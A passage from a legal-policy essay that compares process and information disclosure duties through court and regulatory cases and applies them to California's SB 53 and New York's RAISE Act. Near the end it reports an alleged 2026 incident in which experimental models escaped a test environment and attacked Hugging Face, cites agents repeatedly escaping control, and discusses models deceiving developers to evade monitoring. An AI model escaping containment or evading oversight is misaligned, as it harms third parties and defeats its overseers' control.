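On 20 November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case, with no payment or other settlement terms. In a short public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency said the decision was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The ruling on disclosure controls remains a single trial judge's opinion, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

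### Facial recognition in South Wales

The British courts reached a very different result from the cases above, which taken alone suggest that a tidy procedure is enough to satisfy a process duty. Both sides agreed that the duty in the British case was about process.

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, known as the public sector equality duty, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality, among other things. The duty grew out of the 1999 inquiry into the police response to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. The inquiry found institutional racism, and Parliament responded by requiring authorities to examine their own practices without waiting for a victim to prove an unlawful act.

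South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in April 2017. Cameras scanned crowds, and software named NeoFace Watch compared the faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, objected to having been scanned. Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, reports in the slides *Bridges v South Wales Police* that the police used the system 70 times and scanned Bridges twice, once at a protest. Bridges lost in 2019 but won on appeal in 2020. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. Bridges won on privacy, data protection and the equality duty, the last of which is the ground relevant here.

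In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that the duty at issue was "a duty of process and not outcome", but did not think this made it less important. Good processes tend to produce better-informed decisions and help to hold authorities to account whatever they decide. Under the principles the court drew from earlier cases, an authority must carry out the duty rigorously and with an open mind, and must obtain any relevant material it lacks.

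The lower court had excused the police because there was no particular reason to think the software was biased. The appeal judges said this put "the cart before the horse". The duty was meant to stop an authority from inadvertently overlooking information, so the police could not rely on having none. They had to take reasonable steps to find out what they did not know, though they did not have to do the impossible.

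The police did have some figures from Constable Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts and found 82 correct and 208 false. About 98% of the people in both groups were "white north European". For women, 82% of the alerts were false, compared with 66% for men, although a number of the women's false alerts mainly involved two people with unusually generic faces. Edgell saw no bias in these figures.

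The court said that Edgell used the wrong statistics, because they covered only people who had triggered an alert. To learn whether the software makes more mistakes with one group, one has to divide each group's false alerts by the number of its members who walked past the camera. Edgell's percentages imply about 205 false alerts for white north Europeans and 3 for everyone else, but they don't show how many people in each group were scanned. If the cameras scanned 100,000 people and 1,500 of them were not white north Europeans, the false-alert rate would be about 0.2% in both groups. If only 300 were not white north Europeans, the rate for those 300 would be 1%, roughly five times the rate for white north Europeans.

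The police could not supply the missing numbers because they immediately deleted almost everyone's data to protect privacy. The Court of Appeal accepted this, but the deletion did not mean that nobody could test the software. Having an officer check every match before anyone acted on it was not enough either, because people also misidentify faces and the complaint was that the police had never informed themselves about the software.

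The manufacturer was the other obstacle. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said nobody could rule out bias without knowing which faces the developers had used to train the software. A manager from the manufacturer's group replied that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The judges did not decide who was right, but said that the company's secrecy might be understandable and still did not release the police from a duty they could not delegate.

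The police breached the duty because they had never satisfied themselves, directly or through an independent check, that the software was not unacceptably biased. The court did not find that it was biased. According to the Law Gazette, the breach covered both occasions on which the cameras scanned Bridges and was continuing. A competent independent test would probably have met the duty even if it had found some bias, because an authority that has rigorously considered the effects may decide how much weight to give them. Other parts of the Equality Act might then have stopped the police from using the software.

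*Bridges* is strong evidence against the claim that process duties are empty, because the duty in that case included a duty to inquire. Bridges won because the police had not arranged a test, whereas Weisberg could not use FOIA, a law designed to give people information, to make the FBI run a new one. An AI developer would have a weaker excuse than the police for not testing, since it holds its own training data and can test its own model as often as it likes.

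The case is a limited precedent for AI disclosure. The equality duty does not require an authority to publish what it learns, so Bridges could win without ever seeing a test result. The duty also applies to authorities carrying out public functions, and years of earlier decisions had given the words "due regard" their force. A court could not simply read the same obligations into a statute that requires a company to summarize its assessments.

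### Do judges look behind the procedure?

The more worrying version of the emptiness claim is that even if judges can look closely at a procedure, they may usually not do so, and may accept that a company has complied just because it has a compliance department.

After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, employers adopted formal anti-discrimination policies and procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that judges gradually came to treat these as signs of compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination. She called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organizations a law regulates help determine what it requires.

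To test the theory, Edelman and her colleagues studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. *When organizations rule* (2011) reported that judges deferred to employers' structures more and more over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the case depended on features of the organization that nobody could observe directly. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred a lack of discrimination from such structures without meaningfully examining them.

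The ban on discrimination forbids certain conduct, and the employers used their procedures to argue that the conduct had not occurred. This evidence is therefore not quite about process duties, though people often read it that way. The danger is wider than the usual complaint about process duties suggests. Even under a pure information duty, an AI developer could offer its elaborate review system as proof that it had disclosed everything important, and a busy judge might accept that.

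There are two reasonable objections to Edelman's argument. A grievance procedure that works may prevent discrimination, in which case a judge is right to give it some weight, and some of the employers who won deserved to. Judges may also be more likely to mention an employer's policies when the employee's case is already weak, which would link deference to employer victories even if deference had no effect. The 2015 study partly answers the first objection, because it concerned judges who had not examined the structures and so could not know whether they worked. The second is harder to answer with a sample of written opinions. Such a sample also leaves out the many disputes that settle, and the data in both studies end in 1999.

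Judges sometimes refuse to take a procedure at face value. They did so when the FBI offered vague affidavits in 1980 and when South Wales Police relied on Edgell's 290 alerts. In both cases, the law made the defendant explain what it had done to find the information. The SolarWinds ruling came out differently, partly because the SEC had to find the flaw. *Seven County* also came out differently, because the justices told courts to defer to the agency's choices. How much a process duty demands seems to depend on how fully the defendant has to explain what it did.

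Edelman's finding about unobservable features is still a problem for AI disclosure. Elicitation is hard to observe from outside, and if a developer reports only that a test found nothing, a judge has little choice but to defer. Kilty's first affidavits also lacked detail, and the D.C. Circuit fixed this by requiring details of the search. For a model evaluation, those details would include the tools, the number of attempts and the budget.

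## What have courts and regulators required when the duty is to give the information?

The defense that worked for the FBI and SolarWinds fails under a strict duty to give information, because a careful search or a sound reporting system does not by itself provide it to anyone. Companies accused of breaching such a duty tend to argue that they did give the information. One subscription website had put it behind a link. Austria's postal company had named the types of organization that received a customer's data, but not the organizations themselves. The robotaxi company Cruise had tried to show regulators a video of a crash and relied on them to notice the worst part.

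### Did the information reach the recipient?

Content Services ran a website that offered free software and trial versions of paid programs. To register, customers had to tick a box accepting the terms and waiving their right to cancel. EU law gave consumers at least seven working days to cancel a contract made at a distance, but the sign-up page explained this right only on a linked page. The email that followed contained another link and didn't mention canceling. The company then sent an invoice for €96 for a year's access, with a reminder that the customer had waived the right to cancel.

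Austria's Federal Chamber of Labour, which protects consumers, sued Content Services and won. On appeal, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a link to the required information was enough. *Content Services Ltd v Bundesarbeitskammer* (2012) held that it was not. The distance-selling directive required consumers to "receive" confirmation of the information in writing or in another durable medium, unless the company had already "given" it in that form. The judges reasoned that both words describe a transmission in which the recipient need not do anything. Customers with a link still had to click on it, so Content Services had not given them the information and they had not received it.

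Another article of the same directive said only that consumers must be "provided" with the information before they bought. The judges called this wording neutral and inferred from the change of verb that the legislature wanted more from companies when they confirmed the details. They did not say that a link would satisfy the weaker article, though the contrast suggests that it might. Posting a transparency report on a website, as California and New York require, is much closer to providing than to giving, so someone who never visits the page has no grounds to complain that they didn't receive the report.

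The link also failed because the website was not a "durable medium", as Inner Temple Library's *Content Services Ltd v Bundesarbeitskammer* (2012) records. A substitute for paper has to let consumers keep the information and be sure it stays the same, but a company can change its website whenever it likes. This part of the ruling may matter more for AI, because a developer can revise a system card after release. Unless the law makes the developer keep the old version, an outsider may be unable to prove what the developer originally disclosed.

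Austrian law also gave companies an incentive to supply the required information promptly, because customers had three months to cancel instead of seven working days if the company had not supplied it. An AI statute could create a similar incentive by delaying a model's release until the regulator has the report, as the EU's Code of Practice does for developers that sign it.

A recipient can also have the information and fail to notice it. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her too. According to Cruise, the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

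Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated those meetings for Cruise and General Motors, and Fortune (2024) reported its findings. Cruise had intended to play the full video each time, but a bad connection prevented this in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise sent regulators the video over the following weeks.

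California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless license on 24 October. According to the engineer Dan Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, the department complained that Cruise had not disclosed that the car moved again after the first impact, and had played a video that left out the dragging. Cruise thought it had shown the whole video. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel accepted that nobody had meant to deceive the regulators, and blamed technical trouble, bad decisions and misplaced priorities. But Quinn Emanuel said that Cruise had misunderstood what regulators need to know and when.

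Cruise's written report to the federal road-safety regulator, filed the day after the crash, left out the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible state fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000. The California Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500 in June 2024. That September the federal road-safety regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

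The written report was much harder to excuse than the meetings, where a bad connection could explain why a video did not play. The report omitted something its writers' colleagues had already watched. All three penalties came from settlements, so no court ruled on whether a video that played properly would have been enough without an explanation.

An AI developer could easily do what Cruise did in those meetings. It could send a regulator thousands of test logs, including one that records a successful attack on a company network, with a cover letter that doesn't mention the attack. The regulator would have the information in the sense that mattered in *Content Services*, because it wouldn't need to click on anything, but it could still miss the result for months. A legislature that wants to prevent this has to require the developer to point out its important findings as well as hand over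 its files.

### Was the information specific and intelligible?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask a company what it has done with their data. The answer must include "the recipients or categories of recipient" to whom the company has disclosed the data. When an Austrian citizen asked Österreichische Post, the postal company, it replied at first that it offered personal data to trading partners for marketing. After the citizen sued, the company said that the recipients included mail-order and high-street advertisers, IT companies, mailing-list providers, charities and political parties, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

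Article 15(1)(c) of the GDPR gives people the right to know the "recipients or categories of recipient" of their personal data. In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the CJEU held that the choice between the two does not belong to the company, which must name the actual recipients if the person asks. The law firm Wiggin sets out the two exceptions: the company cannot yet identify the recipients, or it can demonstrate that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

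The judges based the level of detail the company owed on what the citizen might do with the information. People have the right to ask so that they can use their other rights under the GDPR, such as having data corrected or erased, objecting to its use, or suing for damage. Someone who knows only that "IT companies" hold their address doesn't know which companies to ask to delete it.

A similar argument could be made against a vague safety report. "We tested the model for cybersecurity risks and it stayed below our threshold" gives a category of test and a conclusion. A hospital deciding whether to speed up its security updates would want to know what the model had attacked, with what tools, and how often it succeeded. But the argument would be weaker than it was in Austria. The GDPR lists the rights that the information serves, while the American AI laws give the hospital no further rights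 to exercise, so a court would have to infer how much detail is required from a general aim such as public safety. Österreichische Post also owed its answer to one person who had asked a specific question, whereas a transparency report has to serve readers who want quite different things.

More detail does not always help, as another Austrian case shows. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The customer was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, and the company had neither provided it nor properly explained why it could not.

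That judgment was final, but the customer still did not get an explanation. According to the CJEU, the customer then had to bring proceedings against the City of Vienna over enforcing the order. The court handling them needed to know what Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over in practice. The phrase "meaningful information" had been definite enough to establish a breach but too vague to determine how to remedy it. A statute that requires a "summary of results" could have the same problem.

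In February 2025 the CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, even if complete and accurate, because neither is a concise explanation that an ordinary person could follow. The judges suggested that the company might instead say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer that a longer history at one address would have led to approval.

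Whether a disclosure passes this test depends on who reads it. The customer was an ordinary consumer who wanted to know the reason for a refusal. A specialist at the EU's AI Office might learn far more from the raw scores, the prompts and the number of attempts than from a plain-language explanation. It is difficult to satisfy both readers when a statute requires one document for everybody, as California's and New York's do with the transparency report. The long system cards of 2026 partly solve this by including both summaries and detail, although the developer still decides what goes into the summaries.

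Dun & Bradstreet also raised trade secrets. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the CJEU requires the company to show the disputed material in private to the court or the data-protection authority, which decides by weighing the secret against the customer's right to know. According to the court's press release, as republished by Lawyers Week, a country also may not pass a law that rules out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

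Someone outside the company therefore sees the material before the customer loses access to it. California's AI law also makes an exception for trade secrets, but the developer makes its own redactions, so readers of a transparency report depend on the developer's judgment unless an official later investigates.

### Is silence a breach?

When a company says nothing, a court has no link, list or formula to examine. American securities law has dealt with this problem at length, because it contains both a duty to inform investors and a separate ban on misleading them.

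Lexplug's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* describes a subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation that stored bulk liquids in large terminals, including a heavy fuel oil that typically contained about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. The cap threatened demand for the oil and therefore for the subsidiary's storage, but Macquarie did not discuss it in its public filings. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil was shrinking, and its share price fell about 41%.

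Item 303, a disclosure rule, requires listed companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their business materially. This is a duty to give the information, and an investor, Moab Partners, said that Macquarie had breached it. But Moab sued under Rule 10b-5(b), an antifraud rule that bans false statements and the omission of a material fact if leaving it out makes the company's other statements misleading. The federal appeals court in New York let the claim go ahead, reasoning that a breach of Item 303 was enough.

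In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* that the securities antifraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In a half-truth, an omission distorts something the speaker did say, whereas a pure omission is silence that the circumstances give no special significance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them that he had dessert.

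The case decided only who could sue and under which rule. It did not permit companies to keep quiet about what Item 303 requires them to report, though people sometimes read it that way. Moab had warned that companies would enjoy "broad immunity" for fraudulent omissions. The US Supreme Court replied that investors can still sue when a breach of Item 303 produces a half-truth, and that the SEC can still enforce Item 303. Congress can also let investors sue over silence. The law firm Vedder Price notes that Congress did so in Section 11(a) of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements that companies file when they offer shares.

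A duty not to mislead is weaker than a duty to inform because a company can reduce its exposure by saying less. To enforce a duty not to mislead, a regulator has to find a statement and show that the missing fact made it misleading. Under a duty to inform, the legislature chooses the subject, and a company breaches the duty by staying silent on it.

The developer that watched its model break into a company network could have left the result out of its safety report in two ways. If the report says the model failed to break in and mentions only the runs with ordinary settings, it is a half-truth. If the report never discusses network attacks, it looks like a pure omission, which a rule against misleading statements probably does not cover. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend not mentioning network attacks. The ban on false and misleading statements in California's AI law has the same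 gap, so the law's separate reporting duties have to cover such omissions.

Standard headings could narrow the gap, because the Supreme Court's definition allows for silence that has meaning in context. If every developer's report had to contain a section on cyberattacks, and all but one developer listed successful attacks there, the blank section would suggest that the remaining developer's model had none. A regulator could then argue that the blank was misleading. No court has accepted this argument about an AI report, but it is a good reason for a legislature to prescribe headings even if it cannot specify their contents.

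The case also shows how much an information duty depends on its enforcer. *Macquarie* left Item 303's requirements unchanged, but if a company says nothing, investors now have to rely on the SEC to act. An AI statute that only one public office can enforce would depend on that office in the same way.

### When the information is public but hard to use

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to keep a public repository of the ads they have shown and to give qualified researchers access to data that is already public on the platform. X, formerly Twitter, had a repository and a form on which researchers could apply for access, but in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for failing in both duties. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the fine, the first of its kind under the Act,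 also covered X's blue check marks, which misled users about which accounts X had verified.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes an X advertisement repository that was close to unusable. Users had to choose one country, one advertiser and a period, so anyone looking for scam advertisements already had to know who was placing them. The results came as a spreadsheet file after three minutes and 20 seconds, even when the file was empty. The wait had no apparent technical purpose. The user's browser sent a request for the file every two seconds, and X's system produced it only at the hundredth request. When Commission staff sent the requests faster, they got the same files in 15 seconds.

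Much of the information was also missing. A French researcher took a random sample of 250 advertisements from a record of those X had shown to 151 users in France, and found only 58% of them in the repository. The repository contained 52% of a larger set from major advertisers. The Commission retrieved more than 260 entries for one company's German advertisements in May 2024, then repeated the search in June and got an empty file, although the law required X to keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last ran. A separate file on commercial posts ran to 13 gigabytes because X had repeated every entry at least 57 times. The tool for automated searches returned an error message, even to users who paid $100 a month.

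X based its defence on almost exactly the distinction between process and information. The Act requires a "searchable and reliable tool", and X argued that reliability concerned how a platform builds the tool, not whether the tool achieves a specific outcome. It said its engineers' continuous efforts went beyond the reasonable efforts the law demanded.

The Commission relied on the text of the article on repositories, which applies "reasonable efforts" only to ensuring that the information is accurate and complete, not to the reliability of the tool. The Commission therefore applied a strict standard to the tool and a care standard to the information inside it. The CJEU had reasoned in much the same way in *Content Services*, when it drew a conclusion from the legislature's use of "receive" in one article and "provided" in another.

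The Commission read "reasonable efforts" to cover only the collection of information from advertisers. This reading is open to challenge because it gives fairly broad words a narrow meaning. If X had to make only reasonable efforts to keep the repository complete, it could argue that missing advertisements are not automatically a breach. The Commission also relied on the requirement to keep entries for a year, which has no exception for reasonable efforts. Its case on the slow searches, the missing search fields and the broken automated tool does not depend on how the phrase is read.

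The Commission also rejected X's other defenses. X blamed its technical architecture, and the Commission replied that a company has to build a system that can comply with the law. X complained that the Commission had issued no guidance, but the law allowed the Commission to issue guidance and did not require it to. X also pointed out that an independent auditor had concluded that it complied. Unlike many of the judges in Lauren Edelman's studies, the Commission tried the product itself. It said that it did not have to accept an audit at face value, and noted that the same auditor had been unable to get the automated tool to work.

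Researchers who wanted data directly from X also had trouble getting it. For the first ten weeks after the duty took effect, they could buy commercial access or write to a general email address. The second-highest commercial tier cost $5,000 a month. A cheaper tier supplied 10,000 posts a month, while X's users write several hundred million a day. X then introduced its application form. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X approved nobody before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by that May. X rejected some researchers only because they worked outside the EU, although they were studying risks inside it.

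All of this data was already visible to anyone who opened the website, but X's terms of service banned automated collection. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access*, argue that access still matters because blocking such collection drastically limits research. Publishing information one page at a time can therefore defeat a duty meant to enable research, just as a formula can defeat a duty meant to explain a decision to a customer.

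The decision would give a regulator limited help in challenging a badly organized AI safety report. The Commission could rely on words such as "searchable", "reliable" and "multicriteria queries", and on a statement in the Act's preamble that the repositories exist to support supervision and research. A statute that requires a developer to publish a report on its website gives a regulator much less to rely on.

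Getting evidence would be a bigger obstacle. The French researcher could show that advertisements were missing, since ordinary users had seen them. People outside an AI developer have no such evidence of unreported test results unless a whistleblower or an outside tester comes forward.

Enforcement has also been slow. Outside groups told X in October 2023 that its search tool was broken, and the fine came more than two years later. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that X would add better search features, respond faster, make automated access work and let eligible researchers collect public data for free. X has six months to do this and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, thought the proposed audit measures were too weak and the whole plan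 insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points. If enforcing an AI disclosure law took as long, a missing evaluation result would reach the public after several newer models had replaced the one it described.

X is trying to overturn the fine. Its companies and its owner, Elon Musk, filed three cases on 16 February 2026, according to Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, X accused the Commission of a superficial investigation, procedural errors and a "tortured interpretation" of its obligations. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has announced it will support the challenge. The EU said in September that it would defend the fine, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). If the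 EU's General Court accepts X's reading of "reliable", a platform could comply with a search tool that does not work, as long as its engineers had made reasonable efforts to make it work.

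## What do the California and New York frontier AI laws require?

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, with no exception for a developer that tries to comply but fails. But the requirement covers only assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own safety framework, so the developer largely decides in advance what it will have to publish. The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

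### What the public receives

Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) contains most of the disclosure duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. This is a strict duty to provide information, so a developer that omits the release date has not complied, however careful its staff were. However, the required information does not show whether the model is dangerous.

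Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. This is also a strict information duty, since the clause has no exception for reasonable efforts. However, unlike a release date, which every model has, a risk assessment exists only if someone carries one out.

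A developer's frontier AI framework determines which assessments it carries out. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject and then comply with what it wrote. This is a process duty, but the developer chooses the process. It can also change the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Nothing in the text requires it to publish before acting on the change, so it could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and explain the change weeks later.

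A model might break into company networks only when a second team tests it with better tools. The words "pursuant to" could determine whether the developer must report that result. If the developer promised in its framework to test with the best available tools, the result belongs in the report. If it promised only a standard set of runs, it can argue that the second team was doing research outside the framework and that the law does not require a summary of that research.

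The developer also has considerable control over when a report is due. It must report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, and its framework describes how it decides whether a modification is large enough. In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that Google said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, a new frontier model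 was publicly available for a week while the public could read only its predecessor's evaluations.

### What the state receives

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not limit this duty to assessments under the framework. In *Content Services*, the EU's Court of Justice treated a similar change of wording as deliberate, and a California court could do the same. The state would then be entitled to a summary of the second team's runs if they were relevant to internal use, even though the public was not.

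For public reports, the law lists assessments and their results as separate items, but for internal use it mentions only a summary of the assessment. A developer could therefore argue that the summary can leave out the results. The argument is weak, because a summary of a test would normally include its outcome, but a few more words in the statute would have ruled it out.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose these assessments publicly, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill's supporters accepted the removal of this requirement late in the process, along with many other changes, to reduce opposition.

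SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A report can be very short, giving the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use.

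Few events trigger this duty. Most of the definition covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause the mass harm the law calls catastrophic. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those episodes may not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident because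 they injured nobody.

The 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that does not notice one has nothing to report. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained or evaluated. This would add a duty to look for incidents, which the current rules lack.

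### Misleading statements and redactions

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose or how they manage those risks. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The law therefore requires care as well as honesty, since a false or misleading statement made honestly but carelessly is still a breach.

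The good-faith defense covers only the ban on misleading statements. If a developer loses a test result and honestly writes that the model showed no dangerous abilities, it may have a defense for that statement, but the text provides none for leaving a required result out of the report.

A developer that redacts part of a report must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy permits, and keep the original for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and an investigator can ask for it later. But if a developer never includes a result in the draft, readers can't tell that it is missing, and SB 53 has no general rule that developers must keep their test records.

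### What makes a document "compliant"?

A large developer that fails to publish or send a "compliant document" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that published no transparency report would break the law without facing this penalty.

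The law does not define "compliant", so a developer would argue that a document complies if it arrives on time with a true statement under every heading. The committee's analysis supports this argument by stating that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The statute encourages developers to match industry best practice in their reports but expressly does not require it. It calls for "summaries" without setting a length or level of detail.

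The Attorney General would answer by citing the legislature's findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" so that the government and the public receive "timely and accurate information". Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A system card can replace the transparency report only if the developer "publishes the information" the law describes, which suggests that the information matters and not just the document.

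The two sides are partly answering different questions. The committee's remark concerns how well a developer must assess its models and how fully it must describe the work. It does not suggest that a developer may omit the results, which the statute lists separately. The better reading is that a developer must report the results of a framework assessment, but can comply with an accurate summary of a weak one.

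A report with one sentence on each danger, such as "cybersecurity results remained below our threshold", is a harder case because it does give a result of a sort. A court that gave weight to the liberal-construction clause might require the developer to name the test and give the outcome, but it would struggle to find a basis in the text for requiring the number of attempts or the tools. The "standardized" reporting promised in the findings is also difficult to achieve when each company reports against its own framework.

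### Does anyone have to run a test?

SB 53 does not require developers to run any specific test or to make reasonable efforts to elicit a model's capabilities. A court would have to infer any duty to inquire from the law's rules on frameworks.

The strongest support for reading the law as requiring the information itself is its definition of a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document with no protocol for assessing those risks would not meet the definition, and a developer that wrote a protocol and ignored it would breach the duty to comply with its framework. The law also lists the dangers that count as catastrophic, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and expert-level help with biological weapons. The Attorney General could reasonably argue that a framework that omits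 one of these dangers is incomplete.

That lets the state require some kind of assessment, but it does not settle whether the developer must run the model against a realistic network for a week or could ask three engineers for their opinion. The findings include a hope that developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this explains what the act leaves to developers and does not impose a further duty.

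A developer therefore has a legal reason to promise little. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy and thinner than that policy's detailed commitments. According to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed policy remains voluntary. Gallagher writes for an advocacy group that wants stricter laws, and a company may have good reasons to separate legal promises from aspirations. Still, one would expect this split when a law penalizes a company for breaking its own promises but does not require demanding ones.

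The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, sees the lack of prescribed standards as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best ones. This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but a less convincing one for letting each developer set the standard by which the state will judge it.

### The four test cases in California

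Under SB 53, whether each of the four imaginary developers broke the law depends mostly on what it promised in its framework.

| Case | The framework promises thorough tests of network attacks | The framework makes no specific promise about such tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing test** | Breach of the framework | Probably no breach |
| **Weak test** | Breach of the framework | No breach if the report describes the test accurately |
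| **Withheld result** | Breach, because the report omits a required result | Breach if the test still counts as a framework assessment, or if the report is misleading without it |
| **Lost result** | Breach, even though the loss was a mistake | Breach if the test still counts as a framework assessment |

The careful company with the thorough framework can break the law in all four cases, while the company with the vague framework faces the least legal risk if it runs no test or a weak one. SB 53 does little to counter this incentive to avoid rigorous testing, although developers have other reasons to test.

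Even under the strict standard, a court could set a small penalty for a result lost through an honest clerical mistake, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

### New York's two versions

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further. It required a large developer to record, when reasonably possible, the specific tests it used to assess a frontier model and their results, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing. The developer would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

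The public would not have seen the test records, but an investigator who suspected that a company had withheld a result could have asked for them, and a gap would have been evidence of a breach. The records would also have made a weak test easier to spot, because nobody can replicate a procedure without knowing the tools and the number of attempts. The D.C. Circuit demanded similar detail from the FBI about its searches in the *Weisberg* litigation. But the bill would not have helped much with a test that a developer never ran.

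Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough and negotiated changes with the legislature. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's text on most points. It drops the requirement to keep replication records and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. California's list of report contents is more specific than a general ban on unreasonable risk, but the record-keeping requirement was among the most specific parts of the original bill, and neither state now has anything like it.

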